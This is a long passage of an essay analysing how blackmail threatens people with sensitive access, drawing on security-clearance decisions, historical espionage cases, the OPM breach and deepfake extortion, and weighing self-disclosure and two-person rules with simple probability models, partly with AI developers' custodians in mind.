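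The policy created much of the danger it was supposed to prevent. Suppose that losing the job makes up 60 of the 100 units of harm in the worked example, and that the employer dismisses anyone it learns is gay. A gay employee who reports a blackmailer suffers the 60 units for certain, plus 0.3 × 40 = 12 for the risk of wider exposure, or 72 in all. The expected harm is 60 for refusing and 50 for complying, so complying is the least harmful choice. If the employer drops the rule, exposure can cause only the other 40 units of harm. The expected harm is then 38 for complying, 24 for refusing and 12 for reporting.

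Dismissal was only part of the threat. Gay sex was a crime in every US state until the early 1960s, and many people also feared losing their families. An employer could have removed only the threat of dismissal, but in this example that is enough to change the decision.

The astronomer Frank Kameny, whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957, spent years arguing that nobody could blackmail an openly gay employee over being gay. The National Security Agency partly accepted this argument in 1980, when it let a gay linguist, Jamie Shoemaker, keep his clearance on condition that he tell close relatives he was gay and pledge not to give in to blackmail. This was an unusually demanding form of self-disclosure, since the agency wanted his family to know as well as his employer.

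In *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (1991), a study for a Defense Department center, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin checked the blackmail argument against past espionage cases. Of 117 Americans known to have spied or tried to spy since 1945, he identified six as gay. Their motives, mainly money and resentment, resembled those of the other spies. He concluded that none of the six had been a target of blackmail, although one claimed to have acted under coercion.

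Six out of 117 is about 5%, but that can't show whether gay employees were more or less likely to spy, because nobody knew how many gay people held clearances. Exclusion had presumably reduced the number, but it mostly removed people whom investigators could identify and left those who hid successfully and had the most to fear from exposure. If such a secret had made people easy to recruit, some clear cases of blackmail should have turned up among them. The absence of such cases is good evidence against the claim that gay employees as a group were a serious blackmail risk.

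Blackmail did work on John Vassall, a clerk to the naval attaché at the British embassy in Moscow. In 1954 Soviet agents got him drunk at a party, photographed him having sex with men and used the pictures to recruit him. Vassall passed on naval secrets in Moscow and later from the Admiralty in London, until his arrest in 1962. He also took Soviet money, so it is hard to say how long fear alone would have kept him spying.

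The Vassall case shows that a threat to expose a gay official could succeed, so Sarbin's American count doesn't establish a general rule. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and Vassall could not report the trap without confessing to an offense and probably ending his career. The ban on gay people had failed to keep him out of the embassy, and it gave him a strong reason to keep quiet once he was in trouble.

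In July 1991 British Prime Minister John Major ended the automatic bar on clearances for gay people outside the armed forces. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 of August 1995 prohibited discrimination based on sexual orientation in US clearance decisions, and SEAD 4 retains the rule. An adjudicator can still consider a secret relationship that leaves someone open to pressure, but the sex of the partner is not supposed to matter.

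A similar argument began in August 2026 over the FBI's hiring rules. According to Scripps News' *FBI to consider some applicants with history of prostitution under new* (2026), the bureau will now consider the context of some applicants' past encounters with prostitution instead of automatically rejecting those applicants. Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI, called the change "confounding", and Raw Story's *New FBI rules threaten to expose agents to blackmail by foreign* (2026) presented it as a help to foreign spies.

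The comparison with gay employees is imperfect because paying for sex is illegal in nearly all of the United States, and an employer can reasonably see it as reflecting on an applicant's judgment. But an automatic bar has a similar effect on honesty. It gives applicants who think they can hide such an encounter a reason to lie, and those who succeed enter the FBI with a secret that could end their careers. Under the new rule, the bureau may hire more people with this history, but it should know about more of them. Whether that lowers the risk of blackmail depends on how many applicants the old rule deterred and how many hid their history because of it. There seem to be no public figures on either.

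### Who has to know

Disclosure to the government leaves open the difficult question of whether the person must also tell a spouse. Published decisions of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals show how judges have answered it. When the Defense Department proposes to deny a clearance to a contractor's employee, it sends a statement of reasons, and the employee can ask an administrative judge to decide the case at a hearing or on written evidence. The four decisions below come from individual judges applying different editions of the guidelines, so they are illustrations more than settled law.

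The strictest decision is Anderson's (2006) in *ISCR Case No. 03-07915*, which denied a clearance to a 47-year-old veteran who had held one for 29 years. He was having an affair with a woman he had met overseas, had seen her twice in the past year and planned to see her again. His wife didn't know. He thought she would be hurt but that the marriage would survive, and he said he would never sell out his country. Anderson denied the clearance because the affair was both secret and continuing.

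Hyams (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01134*, reached the opposite result for a 58-year-old scientist whose wife also didn't know about his affair. It had lasted about 30 days in September 2002, almost 23 years before the decision. The scientist told a background investigator about it and said he did not want his wife to find out. The government's lawyer argued that this left him open to coercion.

Hyams took the unusual step of reopening the record to ask the applicant by email whether the other woman was a US national, and whether the applicant would compromise national security information to keep the affair secret. The applicant answered yes to the first question and no to the second the same day. Hyams overruled the government's objection to the new evidence and granted the clearance.

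Both men had promised not to betray their country, so the promise doesn't explain the different results. It is also weak evidence, because someone who would give in to blackmail also has reason to make it. How long ago the affair happened probably mattered more. Hyams found that after so long the applicant faced no legal or reputational danger, and inferred that he only wanted to spare his wife's feelings.

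That inference is open to challenge. According to the investigator's summary, the applicant accepted that someone could use the affair to blackmail him. Hyams gave this little weight because the summary relied on stock phrases and had no explanation of how the blackmail would work. Still, a man who has kept something from his wife for 23 years may care a great deal about keeping it secret. Hyams could have asked the applicant what he thought would happen to the marriage if she found out, which would have been more informative than asking whether he would commit a crime.

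Harvey also accepted a secret kept from the family in *ISCR Case No. 16-01436* (2017). The applicant was a 62-year-old linguist who had served with US forces and diplomats in Iraq for more than 11 years. He had an affair with a colleague there from about 2007 until his divorce in 2014. His wife and parents didn't know about it, but he had told security officials, his employer and some friends, and colleagues in Iraq knew that the couple spent nights together.

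He had hidden the divorce from his parents too, and kept up the appearance of marriage by staying with his former wife when he was in the United States. He had worried mainly about the effect on his mother, who had cancer. She died in 2016, and he told his father and son about the divorce shortly after the hearing. Harvey accepted this late disclosure and was convinced that the applicant would report any attempt at coercion. Unlike Anderson and Hyams, who worked from written evidence, Harvey had heard the applicant testify and could consider the man's long service, including injuries in Iraq.

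Officials already knew the linguist's secret, so he could report a blackmailer without confessing anything new. His prediction that he would do so was therefore believable, whereas a promise to keep silent under pressure would have depended entirely on his character.

In *ISCR Case No. 08-07613* (White, 2009), the applicant had also failed to tell the government about an affair. A retired member of the Air Force, he had begun the affair in Ecuador in 2002. He visited the woman about twice a year, sent her roughly $1,800 a year and bought about 15 cell phones for her to resell. On his 2008 clearance form he listed "many short trips" to Ecuador for pleasure but left her out, although the form included a question about foreign associates to whom he had ties of affection. He admitted the affair when an investigator asked about the trips.

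White revoked the applicant's clearance because his admission came too late to count as a prompt correction and he had offered no convincing evidence that the relationship was over. He later claimed, based on what his brother and sister-in-law had told him, that his wife knew, but White found nothing to confirm it. White excused a similar omission on the man's 2006 form because that form had not defined "associate". An employer that wants to rely on the answers therefore needs to ask clear questions.

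The judges disagreed about whether secrecy can help an applicant. SEAD 4 lets an adjudicator give credit for sexual behavior that is "strictly private, consensual, and discreet", and Hyams treated the scientist's silence about the affair as a sign of discretion. White, applying almost identical wording, held that discretion did nothing to cure vulnerability to blackmail. White's reading makes more sense for this purpose, because discretion lowers the chance that a blackmailer will learn the secret but doesn't reduce the harm if one does.

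Honesty with the government mattered in all four cases but was not always enough. Anderson's applicant admitted the affair and lost a clearance he had held for most of his adult life. A colleague in the same position who heard about this might well have concluded that it was safer to say nothing. The linguist's treatment gives people more reason to disclose, because he could keep some family matters private as long as security officials knew enough to help him. The main risk in following this approach is that a current affair can do serious harm when the spouse finds out, even if the employer has forgiven it.

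Britain asks for similar disclosure. Its most intrusive routine clearance, developed vetting, involves a long interview about finances, relationships, sexual history and drug use, and interviews with people who know the applicant. Holders have to report changes in their circumstances, and their managers take part in a yearly security appraisal. As in the United States, elected leaders are largely outside the system, and ministers do not need vetting to take office. The British appeals panel sits in private, which protects the people who appeal but leaves other staff with nothing like the American decisions to help them judge how officials will treat a confession.

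### Disclosure outside the vetting system

Self-disclosure has also defeated threats against people without clearances. In early 1957 the American columnist Joseph Alsop had sex with a man in a Moscow hotel. Soviet agents, who had arranged the encounter, confronted him with photographs and pressed him to cooperate. Alsop told the US ambassador, Charles Bohlen, and left the country. He then wrote a detailed account of the incident and his sexual history for the CIA.

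The Soviets got nothing useful from Alsop, who continued to write columns hostile to them. Around 1970 copies of the photographs reached several prominent people in Washington, but no newspaper published the story during his lifetime. Few targets of blackmail have his advantages. He was an old friend of Bohlen, had well-placed contacts in the CIA, and had no government job to lose.

Alsop's confession ended the Soviet agents' hold over him, but it also gave his secret to people at home who could have misused it. The CIA passed the confession to the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, told senior members of the Eisenhower administration. Some of them disliked Alsop's criticism of their defense policy.

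Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon and the owner of The Washington Post, made his disclosure to the public in February 2019 by publishing emails from American Media, the parent company of the National Enquirer. The tabloid had revealed his affair with Lauren Sánchez the month before, and he had hired investigators to find out how it obtained his private messages. In the emails, the company described intimate photographs it held and offered not to publish them if Bezos said publicly that he had no basis for calling its coverage politically motivated.

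American Media denied that this was blackmail and did not publish the photographs. By releasing the emails, Bezos showed that he would accept embarrassment rather than bargain, and he shifted public attention to the demand itself. He also put the company in legal danger, because it had recently avoided prosecution over a hush-money payment by agreeing with federal prosecutors to commit no further crimes. Publishing the photographs after his public accusation would have been a considerable risk.

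Much of the damage to Bezos had already happened, because the affair was public and only the photographs remained secret. He could also afford lawyers and investigators, and was in little danger of losing his job. A foreign intelligence service would have had less to fear from publicity than a US company under an agreement with prosecutors. An engineer threatened by such a service would usually do better to report privately to an employer that had promised confidentiality, since this could bring help without making the secret public.

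## Where self-disclosure fails

Alsop and Bezos could confess without risking their livelihoods. Most people with sensitive access have more to lose, and many keep quiet even when the rules require them to speak. Others disclose everything they should but remain vulnerable to threats that disclosure doesn't prevent.

### Fear of the consequences

A large study of missing reports is Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues' *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019). The researchers took events that the US Defense Department had already recorded somewhere, such as arrests and positive drug tests, and checked whether each one also appeared in the department's personnel security system. Between 65% and 99% did not, depending on the type of event and how strictly the researchers matched the records. Even the most generous matching found few reports:

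| Event | Number | Share with a matching security report |
|---|---|---|
| Army criminal investigations | 78,484 | 33.8% |
| Alleged sexual assaults | 9,523 | 18.8% |
| Arrests | 687 | 14.3% |
| Protection orders | 182 | 10.4% |
| Positive military drug tests | 64,918 | 9.3% |
| Arrest warrants | 118 | 5.9% |

(The study prints 14.3% for warrants and protection orders as well, but its own counts give the lower figures here.)

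Much of this was a failure by commanders and security managers rather than by people hiding things. Military laboratories, for example, send positive drug tests to the person's commander, so somebody in authority already knew. About 95% of the people in the sample were military, so the rates are a poor guide to civilian engineers. Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that unreported blackmail would be hard to identify because no database records it. Still, a security office that misses most arrests probably hears about very few affairs. Someone who confides in a manager may get little protection if the manager never records the disclosure and then leaves.

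Some people stay silent because they are unsure what they should report. PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, found in an earlier study of 20 agencies that supervisors and coworkers would report genuine security breaches but rarely anything less clear-cut.

The best evidence on fear concerns mental health care. Leidos, a defense contractor, wrote in Defense One (2023) that 15% of the prospective clearance applicants it surveyed had avoided treatment because they might have to report it. The survey covered 300 people, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*, so 15% is about 45 people. People may also disclose one problem and hide another. A participant in *Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking for mental health conditions and substance misuse*, a study of military focus groups, had kept an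 addiction secret while in treatment for post-traumatic stress.

The government says people are wrong to fear losing a clearance for seeking mental health care. In *Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviewed 7.7 million cases and found 1,165 people who lost or failed to gain a clearance over psychological concerns combined with other problems. Nobody lost one solely for seeking care. Military Times' *Mental health doesn't cost troops security clearances, data shows* (2023) found that psychological conditions ranked only seventh or eighth among the grounds for denying or revoking military clearances.

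These figures are reassuring about ordinary counseling, but less so about serious illness. Most of the 7.7 million cases presumably involved no psychological condition, so 1,165 is a tiny share of a group that mostly had nothing to disclose. Jaros, Tadle and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations*, analyzed 295,674 incident reports from fiscal years 2010 to 2015 on people whose problems had come to a security manager's attention. About 6% of the reports concerned mental health. Managers suspended access in 31% of the mental health cases and 25% of the others. Among cases that reached a decision, 37% of the mental health cases ended favorably, compared with 55% of the rest.

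Most of those mental health reports involved depression, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts, so we can infer little from them about someone who sees a counselor after a divorce. But the wait can harm even people who eventually keep their clearance. The median mental health case stayed open for 183 days, and one security manager said contractors with an open case could not work on any of that organization's contracts. Several managers told Jaros and colleagues that employees feared for their clearances and jobs, and some managers avoided opening a formal case because it might damage someone's reputation.

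Reformers have tried asking applicants for less information. A revision of the SF-86, approved by 2017, narrowed its mental health question, and the newer Personnel Vetting Questionnaire has applicants report past marijuana use separately and in less detail than other drug use, according to ClearanceJobs' *Changes to SF-86 Drug Questions Hide a Nasty Surprise for Some Applicants* (2024). For some public trust positions, the *Personnel Vetting Questionnaire* (2023) also includes a promise not to use truthful mental health answers as evidence in a criminal case. Even so, an official quoted by Federal News Network acknowledged that the mental health section of the clearance form had an "intimidation factor".

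Confidentiality has drawn people into treatment who might otherwise have avoided it. The review *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military* describes an Army pilot program, begun in 2009, in which soldiers used confidential alcohol treatment. The Army never expanded the program widely, and the review could not establish why. In 2023, the Pentagon introduced a similar option that lets some service members seek care without their commander learning of it. Such care protects the person's health but may leave the security office uninformed, so it doesn't replace self-disclosure.

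Another approach is continuous vetting, which depends less on people's honesty. By mid-2024, it had produced 54,000 alerts that year about matters nobody had reported, among 4.4 million people, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Security Clearance Reform Makes All of Government More Efficient* (2024). The government still needs people to disclose private secrets that leave no record. The Performance Accountability Council planned to make self-reporting a little easier by adding it to an online portal by September 2026.

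### Stolen confessions

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had copied its background investigation files. The theft affected 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A related theft of personnel records brought the total number of people affected to about 22.1 million.

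The clearance forms listed relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health treatment. Some files also included findings from investigators' interviews. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) describes the contents as "basically all the things that you'd need in order to blackmail someone". This is a slight exaggeration, because many applicants had little to confess.

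US officials blamed the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) on hackers linked to the Chinese government. China denied responsibility and said it had arrested the criminals involved. OPM's director resigned, and the agency tightened its login requirements. It also offered victims credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which Congress later extended through fiscal year 2026. A class action ended in a $63 million settlement in 2022. Credit monitoring can reveal that someone has opened a bank account in a victim's name, but it can't stop a foreign intelligence service from blackmailing the victim over an affair.

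The government also moved most background investigations to the Defense Department, which has been building a replacement computer system since 2016. The department originally expected to finish in 2019 but now aims for fiscal year 2027 (Jones, 2026, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). The Performance Accountability Council is consolidating vetting records into a single repository, which should reduce delays and duplicate paperwork but also makes a successful theft more valuable.

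There is no publicly confirmed case of blackmail using the OPM files. Their best-known use is finding spies. Ladish explains that the CIA kept its own records, so an American diplomat who should have had an OPM file but didn't might be an undercover officer. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution. In 2020 Foreign Policy reported that China had been identifying undercover officers in Africa and Europe, and that former officials suspected stolen data had helped. The identifications began around 2013, before the main theft of clearance files, so other data probably contributed.

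The lack of known blackmail is only mildly reassuring. A foreign service has good reason to hide a successful recruitment, and much of the information will stay useful for decades, since nobody can change their fingerprints or past relationships. But the theft is now more than ten years old, and some targets of a large blackmail campaign would probably have reported it.

Criminals have used stolen confessions much more openly. In 2020 a hacker who had taken therapy records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded about €200 each from thousands of patients. In 2024 a court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of more than 20,000 attempted extortions but only about 20 completed ones. Some payments may never have come to light, and many patients knew that paying could not undo the leak because some records were already online. The result still suggests that very few targets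 of mass blackmail pay, though that could be enough for a spy who needs only one custodian.

People who disclose a secret to their employer may still be hiding it from others. In *ISCR Case No. 09-01509* (Rivera, 2010), a retired Air Force officer had told investigators and his new employer about past affairs with foreign women, but he had not told his family. His priest had advised him to stay silent to protect his marriage. Rivera gave him credit for his openness and granted the clearance, but found that he was still vulnerable to coercion because his family didn't know.

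A blackmailer who obtained a file like this would learn both the secret and who hadn't heard it. The decision in the officer's case is also public. It omits his name but gives enough detail about his career and family that someone might be able to identify him.

Disclosure can even increase a person's blackmail exposure. Suppose a blackmailer has a 2% chance of finding a secret unaided, and its release would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 2. Telling the employer might halve the harm but put the secret in a file that the blackmailer has a 10% chance of stealing. The chance of discovery would then rise to about 12%, and the expected harm to about 6. Disclosure would lower the expected harm only if the chance of theft were below about 2%. If the secret were instead a debt with a 50% chance of coming out anyway, disclosing it would lower the expected harm from 50 to about 28, even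 with the same 10% risk of theft.

These invented numbers leave out the benefit of easier reporting, but they suggest that an employer should write down as little as it can. For an old affair, it might be enough to note that a security officer discussed a personal matter and found no concern.

### Threats based on fabrications

A blackmailer can also threaten to release something false, which the target could not have disclosed in advance. In 2009 a Russian news site published a video that appeared to show Kyle Hatcher, an American diplomat in Moscow, with a prostitute. The US State Department called the video partly fabricated. According to American officials, Hatcher had earlier resisted an attempt to blackmail him and reported it to the embassy. The ambassador defended him publicly, and Hatcher kept his job.

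That video presumably took some effort to produce, but by November 2024 extortionists could send doctored sexual images to more than 100 public servants in Singapore, including ministers, and demand $50,000 in cryptocurrency from each. They had put the targets' faces, probably from public photographs, onto other people's bodies. The authorities told recipients not to pay and to report the emails to the police. Sending the same demand to so many people made the fraud easier to recognize. A single fake aimed at one engineer, with accurate details about a real business trip, would be more convincing.

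Fakes could also help victims by letting them dismiss a genuine recording as artificial. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2025). Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when participants had only read about it, but the denials were largely ineffective when participants saw video.

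The exception for video may have weakened since then, because convincing fakes have become much more common. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found that participants identified fakes correctly about 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing. Convincing fakes make denials of real recordings more plausible, but they also make it harder for an innocent person to prove that a recording is fake.

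A custodian may take little comfort from strangers doubting that a compromising picture is real. A spouse who recognizes the hotel room or the date won't need an expert to authenticate it. A custodian who tells an employer that a genuine recording is fake also gives the blackmailer a second secret to use.

Earlier honesty may help indirectly, because an employer that already knows about someone's real affair has more reason to believe them when they say a different recording is fake. The employer can also promise not to suspend or dismiss anyone over unverified material. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, or to threaten to do so. Like other blackmail laws, it does little against a foreign intelligence service.

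### Relatives abroad

An employee with nothing to hide can still be coerced through threats against relatives, which don't depend on a secret.

The BBC has reported that Iranian authorities detained the sister of one of its Persian-language journalists in London and tried to make the journalist spy on colleagues in exchange for the sister's release. A Uyghur refugee in Britain told the BBC in 2023 that Chinese police had put him in touch with his mother after years of silence, then asked him to inform on Uyghur activists. In both cases, the authorities used a relative within their reach to seek information from someone abroad.

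Chinese agents have also brought the pressure to the United States. In 2017 they flew the elderly father of a former Chinese official to New Jersey to urge his son to return to China and warn him that the family would suffer if he refused. In 2023 a jury convicted three men who had helped the campaign in America, but the convictions could not protect relatives still in China.

None of these targets worked for an AI company, but their cases show that governments coerce people through their relatives, including to recruit informants. The American espionage cases described earlier suggest that such coercion has rarely been a leading motive since the 1970s. The OPM theft may have made it easier, because clearance forms list relatives and close contacts abroad.

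Clearance systems usually ask about foreign relatives and deny access when the risk seems too high. AI developers that did the same could lose many of their best researchers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Broad exclusion would also be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong, and would encourage others to hide family ties. An employer that knows about a vulnerable relative can instead avoid giving the employee sole control over anything critical, and can keep quiet about who holds sensitive access. It might sometimes help the relative leave the country. None of this works if the employee expects to lose their job for mentioning the relative.

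### Other people's secrets

Sometimes a blackmail target has nothing of their own to disclose. In 1953 police in Washington arrested the son of Lester Hunt, a Democratic senator from Wyoming, for soliciting a male undercover officer. Hunt's friends and the columnist Drew Pearson said that two Republican senators threatened to have the son prosecuted unless Hunt left the Senate.

Hunt refused, and a court convicted and fined his son. His opponents then threatened to publicize the case during his reelection campaign. Hunt withdrew from the race in June 1954 and killed himself 11 days later. The conviction was already public record, but his opponents could still tell far more people about it. Hunt could have announced it himself, but that would have exposed his son to the publicity he was trying to prevent.

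The same problem could arise with a wife's abortion or a colleague's addiction. Telling the employer might make the custodian safer from blackmail, but it would take the decision to disclose away from the person with the most to lose. If that person also has a clearance, disclosure could end their career. The clearance system already collects some information about people who never applied, and the OPM theft included data on 1.8 million of them.

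Letting people report the demand without revealing the secret would partly solve this problem. The federal reporting rules described earlier don't list the secret among the details a report should include. An employer could explicitly let custodians omit the secret, so that a custodian would only have to say that someone is threatening to expose a relative. Investigators would have less information, and might need to ask for more if they had to judge whether the threat was credible. But they could still restrict the custodian's access and look for the blackmailer.

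### Which threats remain

Disclosing a secret to an employer works best when the employer is the one the person fears will find out. It helps less if they fear other people finding out, and it cannot remove a threat that doesn't depend on the person's own secret.

| What the blackmailer threatens | What telling the employer does to the leverage |
|---|---|
| To tell the employer about something it would forgive | Removes it |
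| To tell a spouse, relatives or the public | Reduces it, because the job is no longer at stake |
| To tell the employer about something it would punish | Removes it, but the person suffers the punishment |
| To release a fabrication | Leaves it largely untouched, though the employer may be readier to believe a denial |
| To harm relatives abroad | Leaves it untouched |
| To expose someone else's secret | Leaves it largely untouched, because the other person can still be hurt |

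## Two-person rules

A two-person rule can help even against threats that self-disclosure does not weaken. Even if the custodian gives in, the blackmailer gets nothing unless a second authorized person also gives in or fails to notice.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military applies the rule to much of its work on nuclear weapons. The rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a reference page on nuclear command. At missile sites, the hardware helps enforce the rule because a launch requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

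Both members of a pair must pass the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duty. Its criteria include technical skill, emotional stability, sound judgment and a positive attitude toward the work (ClearanceJobs, 2025). A U.S. Air Force instruction from 2013, since replaced, also required each person to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This may be the most important requirement for countering blackmail, because a coerced technician could do the wrong thing in full view of a partner who didn't understand the work.

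The Air Force also marks out no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. Under the 2013 instruction, it was a violation if a lone person in one of these zones had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing.

Many of the current rules in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) stop one person from quietly gaining access that should require two. Critical components may be stored behind two padlocks if no one person can open both, or behind a lock that needs two separate combinations. During some maintenance at missile sites, team members split the combinations, and nobody may learn both. Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair, and a guard controlling entry can't pair with someone already inside. The Air Force also bars people with access to Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways around a weapon's safeguards, from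 any pair that could reach a weapon.

Two people don't have to watch critical components in storage if the components have approved devices that reveal tampering. But such devices may not be reliable. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study in which all 120 types of commonly used seal could be defeated, in about five minutes on average. The Air Force certifies its own devices, so they may be harder to defeat.

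Civilian nuclear plants have sometimes been less strict about lone access. In August 2014, someone inside Belgium's Doel 4 plant drained the oil from the main turbine, shutting the reactor down for about four months. Investigators have never publicly identified the person.

Even the military's two-person rule for nuclear launches does not cover the president. Launch officers check that an order is authentic, but nobody has to approve the president's decision to give it. A company would have the same gap if one executive could order both members of a pair to act, because a blackmailer would then need to coerce only that executive.

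### Banks, the NSA and software companies

Banks call the practice dual control, and European regulators often call it the "four-eyes principle". In a bank, two employees each hold one of the keys or codes needed to open a vault, or one employee enters a large payment and another approves it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) turned to the two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a system administrator, copied a huge number of secret files and leaked some of them in June 2013. The Washington Times (2013) reported, from testimony by the agency's director, Keith Alexander, that about 1,000 administrators had similar access, most of them contractors. Alexander then announced that administrators would need a second administrator present to access or move key information, and that server rooms would require a team of two. According to a news report quoted by the security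 technologist Schneier in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier notes that the Navy took a similar step after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union.

According to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*, Alexander testified that the two people should have comparable authority and experience, which is sensible.

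The NSA told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34 of 40 security measures prompted by the leak. The Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed seven of the 40 in 2016 and found that the agency had only partly implemented two-person access. Auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites they visited, and the agency had no guidance on managing keys. Two people could therefore enter a data center together, as the rule required, and one could tamper with a server while the other was busy elsewhere in the room. The NSA also couldn't document how many people had held privileged access before it tried to reduce the number, because it had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet it no longer had.

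The problem lasted for years. Defense One (2019) reported that the agency's inspector general was still finding data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) listed the same failing. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) said an outside audit had found that the NSA's information security program as a whole was still not effective in May 2025. That finding does not show whether the agency has fixed its two-person controls.

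Software companies apply the rule to code changes and to production access, meaning direct access to live systems. A developer's change can't enter the shared code until someone else approves it. The approval should apply only to the exact version the reviewer saw, because otherwise the developer can add something harmful afterward. The company must also ensure that live systems run only approved code. Production access needs separate protection because an administrator who can log in and edit a running server can bypass code review. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, describes having a second person approve sensitive commands before they run.

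### What the rule does to a blackmailer's chances

Besides making a forbidden act harder to hide, as in the earlier worked example, a two-person rule means that one victim no longer suffices.

Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has a 5% chance of yielding to a blackmailer. If two custodians decide independently, the chance that both yield is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

Colleagues are rarely fully independent. They may share a manager, a grievance or a fear of the same dismissal policy, and two colleagues who are having an affair with each other share a secret. If each yields to blackmail with probability *p* and the correlation between them is *r*, the chance that both yield is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.2, that chance is 1.2%, almost five times the 0.25% it would be if they were independent. If one yields, the chance that the other does too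 is 24% rather than 5%.

Both calculations assume that the blackmailer has to work with a particular pair. A blackmailer who can test all 20 custodians at a company and then choose the pair is much more likely to succeed. If the custodians decide independently, the chance of finding at least one who yields is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the chance of finding at least two is about 26%. The rule still cuts the blackmailer's chances by more than half, but the reduction is far smaller than the twentyfold one in the first calculation.

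The blackmailer also risks being reported each time they approach another custodian. The table assumes that the blackmailer approaches the 20 custodians one at a time and has to stop as soon as one of them refuses and reports it.

| Share of refusers who report | Chance of finding one who yields | Chance of finding two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 26% |
| 3% | 51% | 19% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |

A willingness to report helps even without a two-person rule, but the two together are much stronger than either alone. An employer that punishes people for admitting to a secret therefore also weakens its two-person rule.

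Choosing the pair at random, just before the action, helps even more. If the blackmailer has already approached all 20 people and none has reported it, the chance that both members of a random pair have yielded is still only 0.25%, or 1.2% with the correlation of 0.2. By contrast, requiring three people but letting the blackmailer choose them leaves a 7.5% chance of success, even if the custodians are independent. Random assignment and independence therefore matter more than the exact number of people.

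A random draw protects much less if someone can repeat it. Suppose two of the 20 have yielded, and one of them submits a forbidden request. The draw picks the other as approver one time in 19. If the requester can withdraw the request and try again without anyone noticing, 13 attempts give slightly better than even odds of drawing the other. The system should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and a third person should look into rejected requests.

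The rule doesn't protect against some demands, such as revealing a secret technique, which a custodian can describe without anyone's approval. It can also backfire when a blackmailer wants to prevent something. If switching off a dangerous AI system takes two people, either of them can block it, and the chance that at least one has given in is almost 10%, about twice the risk with one person in charge. It makes more sense to require two people to start or release something dangerous and to let one person stop it.

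### Approval without checking

The calculations treat the second person as someone who will notice a forbidden act and object. Often the second person doesn't notice.

In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent almost $900 million. The bank required three people to approve the payment. All three misunderstood the same setting in the payment software, so the second and third approvals didn't catch the mistake. A coerced employee could exploit the same kind of shared misunderstanding.

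Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nearly 300 nurses giving more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The nurses almost always carried out a second check when the rules required one, but the check was rarely independent, usually because one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. Checks done this way did not reduce errors compared with a check by a single nurse.

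Software reviewers also miss a lot, even when their only task is to find problems. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. Those flaws were not disguised, whereas a coerced programmer would presumably try to make harmful code look like an ordinary mistake or bury it in a large, boring change.

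People who check for rare problems also become less attentive over time. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, setting off several alarms, and reached the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan recount that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. Someone who approves 40 harmless requests a day is in much the same position. An employer can limit the problem by requiring second approval for fewer actions, and can measure it by occasionally submitting a harmful request to see who approves it.

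Adding more approvers may make each of them less careful. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States by mistake. Several teams had missed the warheads, and a navigator had inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had no warheads. New procedures then made a single munitions officer responsible for custody of the weapons, according to the Associated Press. This suggests that a two-person rule should still make one named person answerable for each check.

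### Deference and silence

A second person may notice something wrong and still say nothing, particularly to someone senior. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, crew members failed to monitor or challenge one another's mistakes, and the captain was usually the one flying. Their own lives were at stake, which gave them a much stronger incentive to speak up than a junior engineer has when a manager says that a release is urgent.

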